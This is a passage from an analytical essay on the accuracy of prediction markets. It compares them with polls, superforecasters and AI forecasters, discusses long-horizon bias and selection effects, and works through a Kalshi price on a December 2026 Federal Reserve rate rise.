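| All | 103 | 50 | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The markets contained useful information overall, but in economics they did no better than someone who assumed every finding would replicate. They were also too optimistic, since the average closing price was 63 cents and 49% of the findings replicated.

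The markets did better than the surveys by seven findings, all in psychology. Prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58 and survey answers at 0.56, so the surveys ranked the findings nearly as well. When the two fell on opposite sides of 50%, the market was more pessimistic in all but one case, which helped because both were generally too optimistic. Correcting the survey answers for optimism might remove much of the markets' advantage.

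Later work also found that markets and surveys give similar answers. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports a correlation of 0.90 between market prices and survey beliefs across 41 findings. SCORE, a much larger US government programme, drew on 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Its experts were "reasonably accurate" at predicting replication, according to the Population Association of America's 2026 summary, *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes*.

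### Why distant prices move towards 50 cents

Replication markets settle within months or a few years, and prices tend to be more biased when contracts have longer to run. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) examined 512,612 transactions in 1,787 Intrade markets, all lasting about a month or more, and found that prices were too close to 50 cents. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In politics the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger when a contract had more than 100 days to run.

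Their explanation is that waiting for settlement costs more for whoever buys the expensive side. Suppose a trader values $1.10 at settlement as much as $1 today. If a Yes contract costs 80 cents, she will buy it only if she puts the chance of Yes above 88% (0.80 × 1.10). A No contract costs 20 cents, so she will buy it only if she puts the chance of No above 22%, and so the chance of Yes below 78%. The wait therefore keeps out traders whose estimates are up to 8 points above the Yes price, but only up to 2 points below it.

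This changes the price, as in an example with 100 traders who have equal budgets and care only about expected profit. Of these, 20 put the chance of Yes at 70%, 30 at 85% and 50 at 95%. If the contract settles at once, the price is 80 cents, because 80% of the money is on Yes. If they have to wait, the 30 traders in the middle won't pay more than 0.85 / 1.10, or 77.3 cents. The price falls to that level even though nobody has changed their opinion, and 18 of the 30 buy while 12 stay out. Waiting also raises the price of unlikely events, so both high and low prices move towards 50 cents.

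Far-off events are also harder to predict because less is known about them, but that alone need not bias prices. Well-informed traders could in principle have profited from the bias. In the later half of the data, buying every contract priced above 50 cents and betting against every contract below that price returned 9.55% on average, though a trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing.

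Prices in Le's more recent Kalshi data show the same lean towards 50%. The average recalibration slope is 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before closing.

The longer a contract takes to settle, the more a trader loses by not investing the money elsewhere. Suppose she can earn 5% a year elsewhere and plans to hold her contracts until they settle. If an event is impossible but its contract settles in five years, she has no financial reason to bet against it until the Yes price passes about 22 cents, or about 7 cents if the exchange pays 3.5% a year on the position. A 5-cent price on a catastrophe within five years may therefore reflect little more than the returns traders give up while they wait.

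Page and Clemen conclude that markets on events a year or more away will either fail to produce a price or produce a biased one. They have little data at that range, since their longest market lasted 649 days. They also doubt that paying interest at the bank rate would solve the problem. Intrade paid it on balances above $20,000, yet the bias remained. A skilled trader who makes 2% on each quick bet can earn more than 10% from five such bets, so she has little reason to tie up money for a year at the bank rate.

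Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, is more hopeful. Kalshi began paying interest on positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, too recently for real multi-year markets to show the effect, so Maresca simulated markets with language models as the traders. Extending the time to resolution from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 points, much less than Page and Clemen found, and paying interest restored about 83% of the lost accuracy. Interest also raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. But the simulated traders all received the same information regardless of the time to resolution. Human traders who enjoy quick bets may also need more than the bank rate to give up those bets.

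Heavier trading may also improve accuracy. In Asterisk's data, markets that lasted at least 90 days were more accurate if they had more volume, but volume had no significant relationship with accuracy in shorter ones. Page and Clemen, however, found that volume had no effect on the bias.

### Asking people for their estimates

A prediction poll avoids the cost of waiting because nobody has to tie up money. Participants state probabilities, the organisers score them against the outcomes, and a formula combines the answers. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, compared polls with markets in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. More than 2,400 people, randomly assigned to one method or the other, forecast 261 events over two seasons.

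Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of poll answers. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, and corrected the result for systematic errors. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions.

*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods using the same people. Each of 535 traders had to state a probability before placing an order. The 113 questions stayed open for 102 days on average and included whether Iran would blockade the Strait of Hormuz and whether China would seize a disputed shoal. The table halves the published Brier scores to match the 0-to-1 scale used earlier.

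| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Average of the most recent fifth | 0.125 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| The same, moved away from 50% | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the market price and the final poll figure | 0.105 |

The last adjustment to the poll squares the odds, which turns a 70% forecast into 84%. This helps because each person knows only part of what the group knows, so an average of their answers is too cautious. Squaring the odds implied by the market prices did not improve them.

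The difference between 0.105 for the adjusted poll and 0.114 for the market could easily be due to chance. The statistical evidence that combining them improves accuracy is stronger, so people's stated beliefs contained information that their trades had not put into the price. The poll scored 0.116 and the market 0.136 in the first half of a question's life, but they were nearly level in the second half, at 0.096 and 0.093.

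Neither experiment shows that a poll would beat a busy market with real money. Atanasov and colleagues ranked their traders by earnings in the tournament, while Dana and colleagues gave theirs a flat $250 gift card for taking part in at least 25 questions. Dana's traders could also see the market price when they stated their beliefs, so their answers partly reflected the market. Atanasov's 2017 experiment did not have this problem because it used separate groups for the poll and the market.

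The polls are still affordable. A year of forecasts would have cost about $134,000 in gift cards if all 535 of Dana's traders had qualified for payment.

### Expert forecasters and AI

Organisers can also ask only the best forecasters. The top 2% in the same tournament became known as superforecasters, and their combined forecasts were about 30% better than those of the US intelligence community, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Atanasov and colleagues excluded superforecasters when they compared polls with markets, so the polls' success there was not due to them.

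AI systems could make forecasts much cheaper, since they can answer questions that nobody wants to trade. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports early scores from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public 0.121. On questions taken from markets, the best AI models scored 0.122 if they could see the crowd's forecast and 0.136 if they could not. That difference matters for subjects without a busy market, where AI has no good price to copy.

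Those AI scores come from 2024 models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and today's models are far more capable. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026) describes work from 2025 that narrowed but did not close the gap between AI and superforecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would match the best human forecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

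More recently, in August 2026, Hoffman, citing the institute, reported that Kalshi's score of about 0.09 three months before closing was on a par with that of superforecasters and better than those of leading AI models. Hoffman doesn't indicate that all three answered the same questions, and a different mix of questions could easily reverse the order. AI may have caught up with superforecasters by December 2026, but none of these figures can show whether it did.

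Testing AI on past events is difficult because a model may have learned the answers in training, and telling it to forget them doesn't reliably work. Live benchmarks such as *ForecastGym* (2026) avoid this by using questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

Predicting whether findings will replicate has been hard for machines. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability*, report that SCORE's automated systems could not tell findings that replicated from those that did not. The systems used methods such as knowledge graphs and simulated prediction markets, so the result is weak evidence about the latest language models. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, entrants in a later public contest did better in the second round than in the first but still gave high scores to many findings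 that failed to replicate.

Polls and AI can forecast questions many years away without anyone locking up money, but organisers still have to decide whose forecasts to trust. The weights in Dana's poll came from questions that settled within months. Someone who wants a forecast for 2036 can choose people or models with good records on questions that settle quickly, but will have to wait ten years to score the forecast.

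## Whether a good record carries over to other questions

Someone who trusts a market price on a coup or an epidemic usually knows little about how accurate prices on coups or epidemics have been. She trusts it because markets have done well elsewhere. Written out in full, her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Prices have been accurate on the questions that exchanges list.
2. Other questions are similar enough to the listed ones.
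3. The causes of accuracy on the listed questions would be present on the others too.
4. Prices on the other questions therefore deserve trust.

People tend to go straight from a good record on some questions to confidence about others. Asterisk reports that Polymarket's chief executive has called his site "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now" and that Kalshi's has called prediction markets "quintessential truth machines". Neither limits the claim to particular subjects. Researchers can generalise in the same way. *The knowability of the future*, the preprint on a million forecasts, used good overall calibration to suggest that the future may be knowable "more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more cautious and mentions errors "in highly consequential areas". The economist Alex Tabarrok quoted that abstract in October 2026, but gave "Can't beat that"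 as his own verdict on the calibration.

### What an average hides

Imagine an exchange where sport makes up 85% of the volume and its prices are off by 1 percentage point on average, while all other prices are off by 8. Weighted by volume, the average error is

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 8 = 2.05 points.

That describes neither group. Someone looking at a contract on bird flu would expect an error of 2 points when she should expect 8.

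If every question counts equally and sport makes up a quarter of them, the average error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 8, or 6.25 points, although no price has changed. If sport grows from 85% to 95% of volume, the volume-weighted error falls from 2.05 to 1.35 points. The exchange could then advertise that its errors had shrunk by a third, although the only change was that its coverage had narrowed.

Weighting by question does not always make the record look worse. On Kalshi, politics is the worst-calibrated subject in Le's data, and it makes up a larger share of contracts traded than of questions listed. Le's calibration gaps for the six subjects average about 2.3 points when weighted by contracts and 1.4 when weighted by questions. A reader could not tell from either average that the gap in politics is 11.7 points.

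Weighting a record by volume also tends to give late prices more influence. In Kalshi's first month of election trading in 2024, the last five days accounted for 63% of the volume, according to Crane and Strumpf. A volume-weighted score for that month would mostly reflect prices from the final week, when the polls were nearly complete.

Separate records for each subject help, but even one subject can combine contracts whose prices differ widely in reliability. One to three hours before closing, political prices on Kalshi look nearly calibrated, with a recalibration slope of 0.93 (1 is ideal). Le found that this came from mixing very different contracts. Those on the Trump administration had a slope of 1.08 and those on the Electoral College 1.81. A small group on the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, meaning that higher prices went with slightly lower chances, probably because the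 markets were thinly traded and their prices out of date.

The markets on whether scientific findings would replicate have the same problem. They correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of 103 findings. But Gordon and colleagues report that only three of the 31 findings the markets expected to fail replicated, so those forecasts were right 90% of the time. The other 72 forecasts, which predicted that a finding would replicate, were right 65% of the time. The overall rate therefore understates how reliable the markets were when they predicted failure and overstates how reliable they were when they predicted success.

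### Selected questions

Prediction markets have a record only on questions that exchanges chose to list and people chose to trade. These questions tend to be popular, close to settlement, easy to settle and legal to trade. Each of these traits can make a question easier or harder to forecast.

Popular subjects attract informed traders and have plenty of free data, but people like suspense and would rather bet on a close race than a foregone conclusion. For this reason, Decker calls the relationship between a market's size and its accuracy "hopelessly confounded." A short horizon leaves less time for surprises, but whether bitcoin rises or falls over the next five minutes is close to a coin flip. A contract on an official statistic is easy to settle, but exchanges often set the threshold near the expected figure, where the outcome is most uncertain. The law keeps most contracts on wars off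 US exchanges, which probably helps the exchanges' record, because wars are hard to predict when governments hide their plans.

Interest rate questions can make prediction markets look more reliable than they are on other subjects. Asterisk counted 1,647 markets that could help people interpret the news, with $1.25 billion of trading, and 85% of that money was on US interest rates. The median market had a volume of only $13,000 by the end of 2025. Central bankers usually prepare the public for their decisions, whereas nobody prepares the public for a bank failure. A volume-weighted score for these markets would therefore mostly measure how well traders forecast announcements that officials had already hinted at.

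Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compares Polymarket with the company's Superforecasters on the 25 recent meetings of four central banks for which both had forecasts. Using the same questions makes the comparison fair, but the results are little evidence of accuracy on subjects that only one of them, or neither, covers.

In sport, selection does not make the markets look better than they are. Rothschild (2026), in his *Comment on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, tested Polymarket's prices just before games against a deliberately simple Elo model, which raises a team's rating when it wins and lowers it when it loses. He also included the margin of victory and trained the model only on earlier seasons.

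On 557 baseball games in 2025, Rothschild's model had a slightly better Brier score than the market (0.2356 versus 0.2389), but the difference is too small to mean much. The two were statistically tied in American football and ice hockey. In basketball, the market had a small but significant advantage, which Rothschild attributes entirely to public reports on injuries and rest that his model did not use.

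He concludes that sports traders have little private information to add, while knowledge about politics and geopolitics is scattered among many people, so markets can add more there. If so, the sports record understates what markets can contribute elsewhere. Decker's comparisons support this. The only rival forecasts that the markets did not consistently beat came from sports betting. On geopolitics, they beat ViEWS, an academic system at Uppsala University that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. But prices can beat a rival's forecasts and still be inaccurate, and the comparison covers only conflicts that had markets.

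The record on geopolitics is also short. In *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi describe their study of a market run in 2023 and 2024 as the first evidence on how accurately a real-money market forecasts geopolitical events.

Le's study tests fairly directly whether results carry over. When Le leaves out the slope for one combination of subject, time left and trade size, the formula fitted to the others predicts it well, accounting for about 71% of the variation. When Le leaves out a whole subject, the formula predicts poorly, partly because it uses a separate adjustment for each subject and can't estimate one for a subject it has no data on. But anyone who applies the record on sport and inflation to epidemics faces the same difficulty.

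### Supplying what a market lacks

Accurate prices seem to need money at stake, informed traders, public data and clear settlement. Subjects that attract little interest often lack several of these conditions, and a sponsor can supply some of them more easily than others.

Money is the simplest condition to supply, since a sponsor can run an automated market maker or offer prizes, as Hypermind does. A lack of money can matter even when the other conditions are met. Financial contracts have expert traders, abundant data and official figures to settle them, yet Baird-Remba (2026), in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use*, reports that trading in them is so patchy that orders have an outsized effect on prices. But Decker found that more money had no short-run effect on accuracy, so money alone may not help.

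A sponsor can also invite people who know the subject. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* describes pilot markets in which meteorologists and climate scientists traded through an automated market maker using Hanson's scoring rule. The scientists adapted quickly and could connect their own models to the market through software. The pilots were a proof of concept for markets on greenhouse gases and global temperature over the next two or three decades. They showed that experts can use such a market, but not that its prices for 2050 would be accurate.

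Careful drafting can make settlement clearer, often by narrowing the question. Public data are the hardest to supply. If nobody is testing for a disease, traders can't learn how far it has spread, however large the subsidy. A sponsor could pay for the tests, but most of the benefit might then come from the tests rather than the market. Information about a secret military plan exists, but the people who have it may not legally trade on it.

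Design choices can also conflict. Rothschild suggests limits on stakes, verified identities and operators that earn money from data and forecasts instead of trading fees. He would set the tightest limits where an event is easy to influence. But a limit can stop a well-informed trader from correcting a price, as he said of PredictIt in 2022. A strict limit makes sense for a contract on which word a politician will use, but for a national election, which no single trader can easily swing, the lost accuracy may outweigh the benefit.

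Kalshi's on-request contracts, which Gouker describes, don't need a crowd because market makers quote the price. The quote may be accurate, but it comes from a few firms that want to make a profit, so the record of prices set by thousands of traders is not much of a guide to how accurate it is.

### A good price on a game and a rough price on an outbreak

Even an accurate price may be useless. If a basketball team's chance of winning is exactly 60% and the price is 60 cents, hardly anyone except bettors will act differently because of it.

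An imprecise price can matter more when the market is about a disease. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in early May 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. That chance later fell to 5%, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. A similar Kalshi contract put the chance at 7%, but it was for the WHO declaring a public-health emergency of international concern, which is a different declaration.

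Suppose a clinic can spend $20,000 on protective equipment that would save it $1 million in such an emergency. Buying is worthwhile if the chance of the emergency is above 2%. At Kalshi's price of 7%, the clinic should buy, and that would still be right if the price were three times the true chance, which would then be 2.3%. If the price were four times the true chance, buying would be a mistake, but it would lose the clinic only $2,500 on average ($20,000 − 1.75% × $1 million).

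The clinic needs the price early, though. A market is most useful when everyone is ignoring the risk, but that is also when the fewest people trade on it. Traders had put about $14 million into Polymarket's contract by the time Scientific American published its article, but the ship was already in the news.

The wording of a question can also make an accurate price useless. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model depend on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. The Asterisk author argues that a firm choosing a supplier would learn little from them, because the period is too short and the ranking is too weak a measure. He thinks more highly of 196 markets on tariff policy, which had $144 million of trading. In mid-2025, for instance, prices mostly implied a 60% to 80% chance that the US and China would reach a tariff agreement before a 90-day deadline. An importer could have used that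 to decide whether to delay a shipment.

Somebody also has to act on the forecast. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* quotes a report that compares an ignored forecaster to Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed.

### The alternatives to a flawed price

Defenders of prediction markets can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that markets should be judged against the available alternatives rather than against perfect accuracy. A price that is wrong by 8 points may be much better than a minister's hunch or a confident prediction from a television guest.

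Good evidence supports this reply. Some questions on the ForecastBench benchmark come with the current market price. *The copier line* reports tests of 527 forecasters on such questions. Of these, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. Organisations may also replace a flawed price with something weaker. The report that fp21 discusses found robust evidence for human forecasting and quantitative prediction, but little for "foresight" methods, despite their growing popularity in the private sector.

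The ForecastBench result shares a limit with the markets' own record, since every question in that test already had a market. The market price is also not always the best forecast available. Good Judgment reports that a week before the 2026 midterms, the Superforecasters gave the Democrat in the Kansas Senate race a 52% chance, while Polymarket's traders gave him 38%. Polymarket's price had risen to 53% by the eve of the election, and the Democrat won.

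AI is also changing the alternatives to prediction markets. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which Alexander believed. That would require an average gain of about 5% a day, and one winner's account doesn't show how many others lost. The claim may still be consistent with the ForecastBench result, because a trader can pick the few contracts whose prices look most wrong, while a benchmark scores every question. An AI forecaster can also answer questions that no exchange lists and that therefore have no market price.

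The defenders' reply is a reason to use a price until a better forecast is available, and to compare it with other forecasts where they exist, but not to assume that it is accurate.

### Reading a price on the Federal Reserve

On 4 December 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi traders price 95% chance of Fed rate rise in December* (2026). The rise would take the Fed's range from 3.75–4% to 4–4.25%. How far should a reader trust that estimate?

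The Fed announces its range, so the contract is easy to settle, but reports about it can still mislead. The headline of EconoTimes' *Kalshi prices 90% chance of Fed holding rates on Dec. 9* (2026) was wrong, and the article itself described a 90% chance of a rise. The article's average forecast for the top of the range, 4.23%, fits a rise. A 90% chance of a rise from 4% to 4.25% gives an average of 0.9 × 4.25 + 0.1 × 4, or 4.225%, while a 90% chance of no change would give about 4.03%.

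The meeting was five days away, so traders' money would not be tied up for long. The implied chance had been 75% on 8 November, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi prices 75% chance of higher Fed rate band in December* (2026). Traders learned more in the following weeks, so the later rise doesn't mean 75% was wrong.

Traders had exchanged 40.9 million contracts on the December meeting, up from 18.5 million on 20 November. That is a busy market, but volume counts only past trades, and a reader also needs to see the offers still open. If traders are bidding 94 cents for large quantities and offering to sell at 96, the 95% is a fair summary. If the best bid is 88 cents for a few hundred contracts, the 95% may reflect little more than the last trade. Even a two-cent gap matters this close to 100%, because 94 cents implies a 6% chance of no rise and 96 cents implies only 4%.

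The corrections for known bias in finance and economics markets are too small to change most decisions. Le's slope for these markets between two days and a week before closing is 1.07, which turns 95% into about 96%. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to economics contracts gives about 97%.

Futures on the Fed's interest rate provide a rival forecast to Kalshi's. They pay according to the average overnight rate over the month. A 0.25-point rise on 9 December would apply to the last 22 of the month's 31 days, so it would add 0.25 × 22/31, or 0.177 points, to December's average. Suppose the overnight rate was 3.88% before the meeting and the futures price implied an average of 4.05%. The implied chance of a rise would be (4.05 − 3.88)/0.177, or 96%. If the overnight rate was really 3.89%, the chance would be 90%. Futures prices could therefore confirm that a rise was very likely, but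 not distinguish 93% from 97%. The two forecasts are also not fully independent, since traders on Kalshi can see futures prices.

If the order book was deep and futures prices were broadly consistent with the forecast, a company could reasonably have planned for a rise while keeping enough cash to cope without one. The same article gave a 55% chance that the range would be 4.25–4.5% after the January meeting. That outcome was almost eight weeks away and depended partly on what the Fed did in December, so a reader would have to check that price separately.
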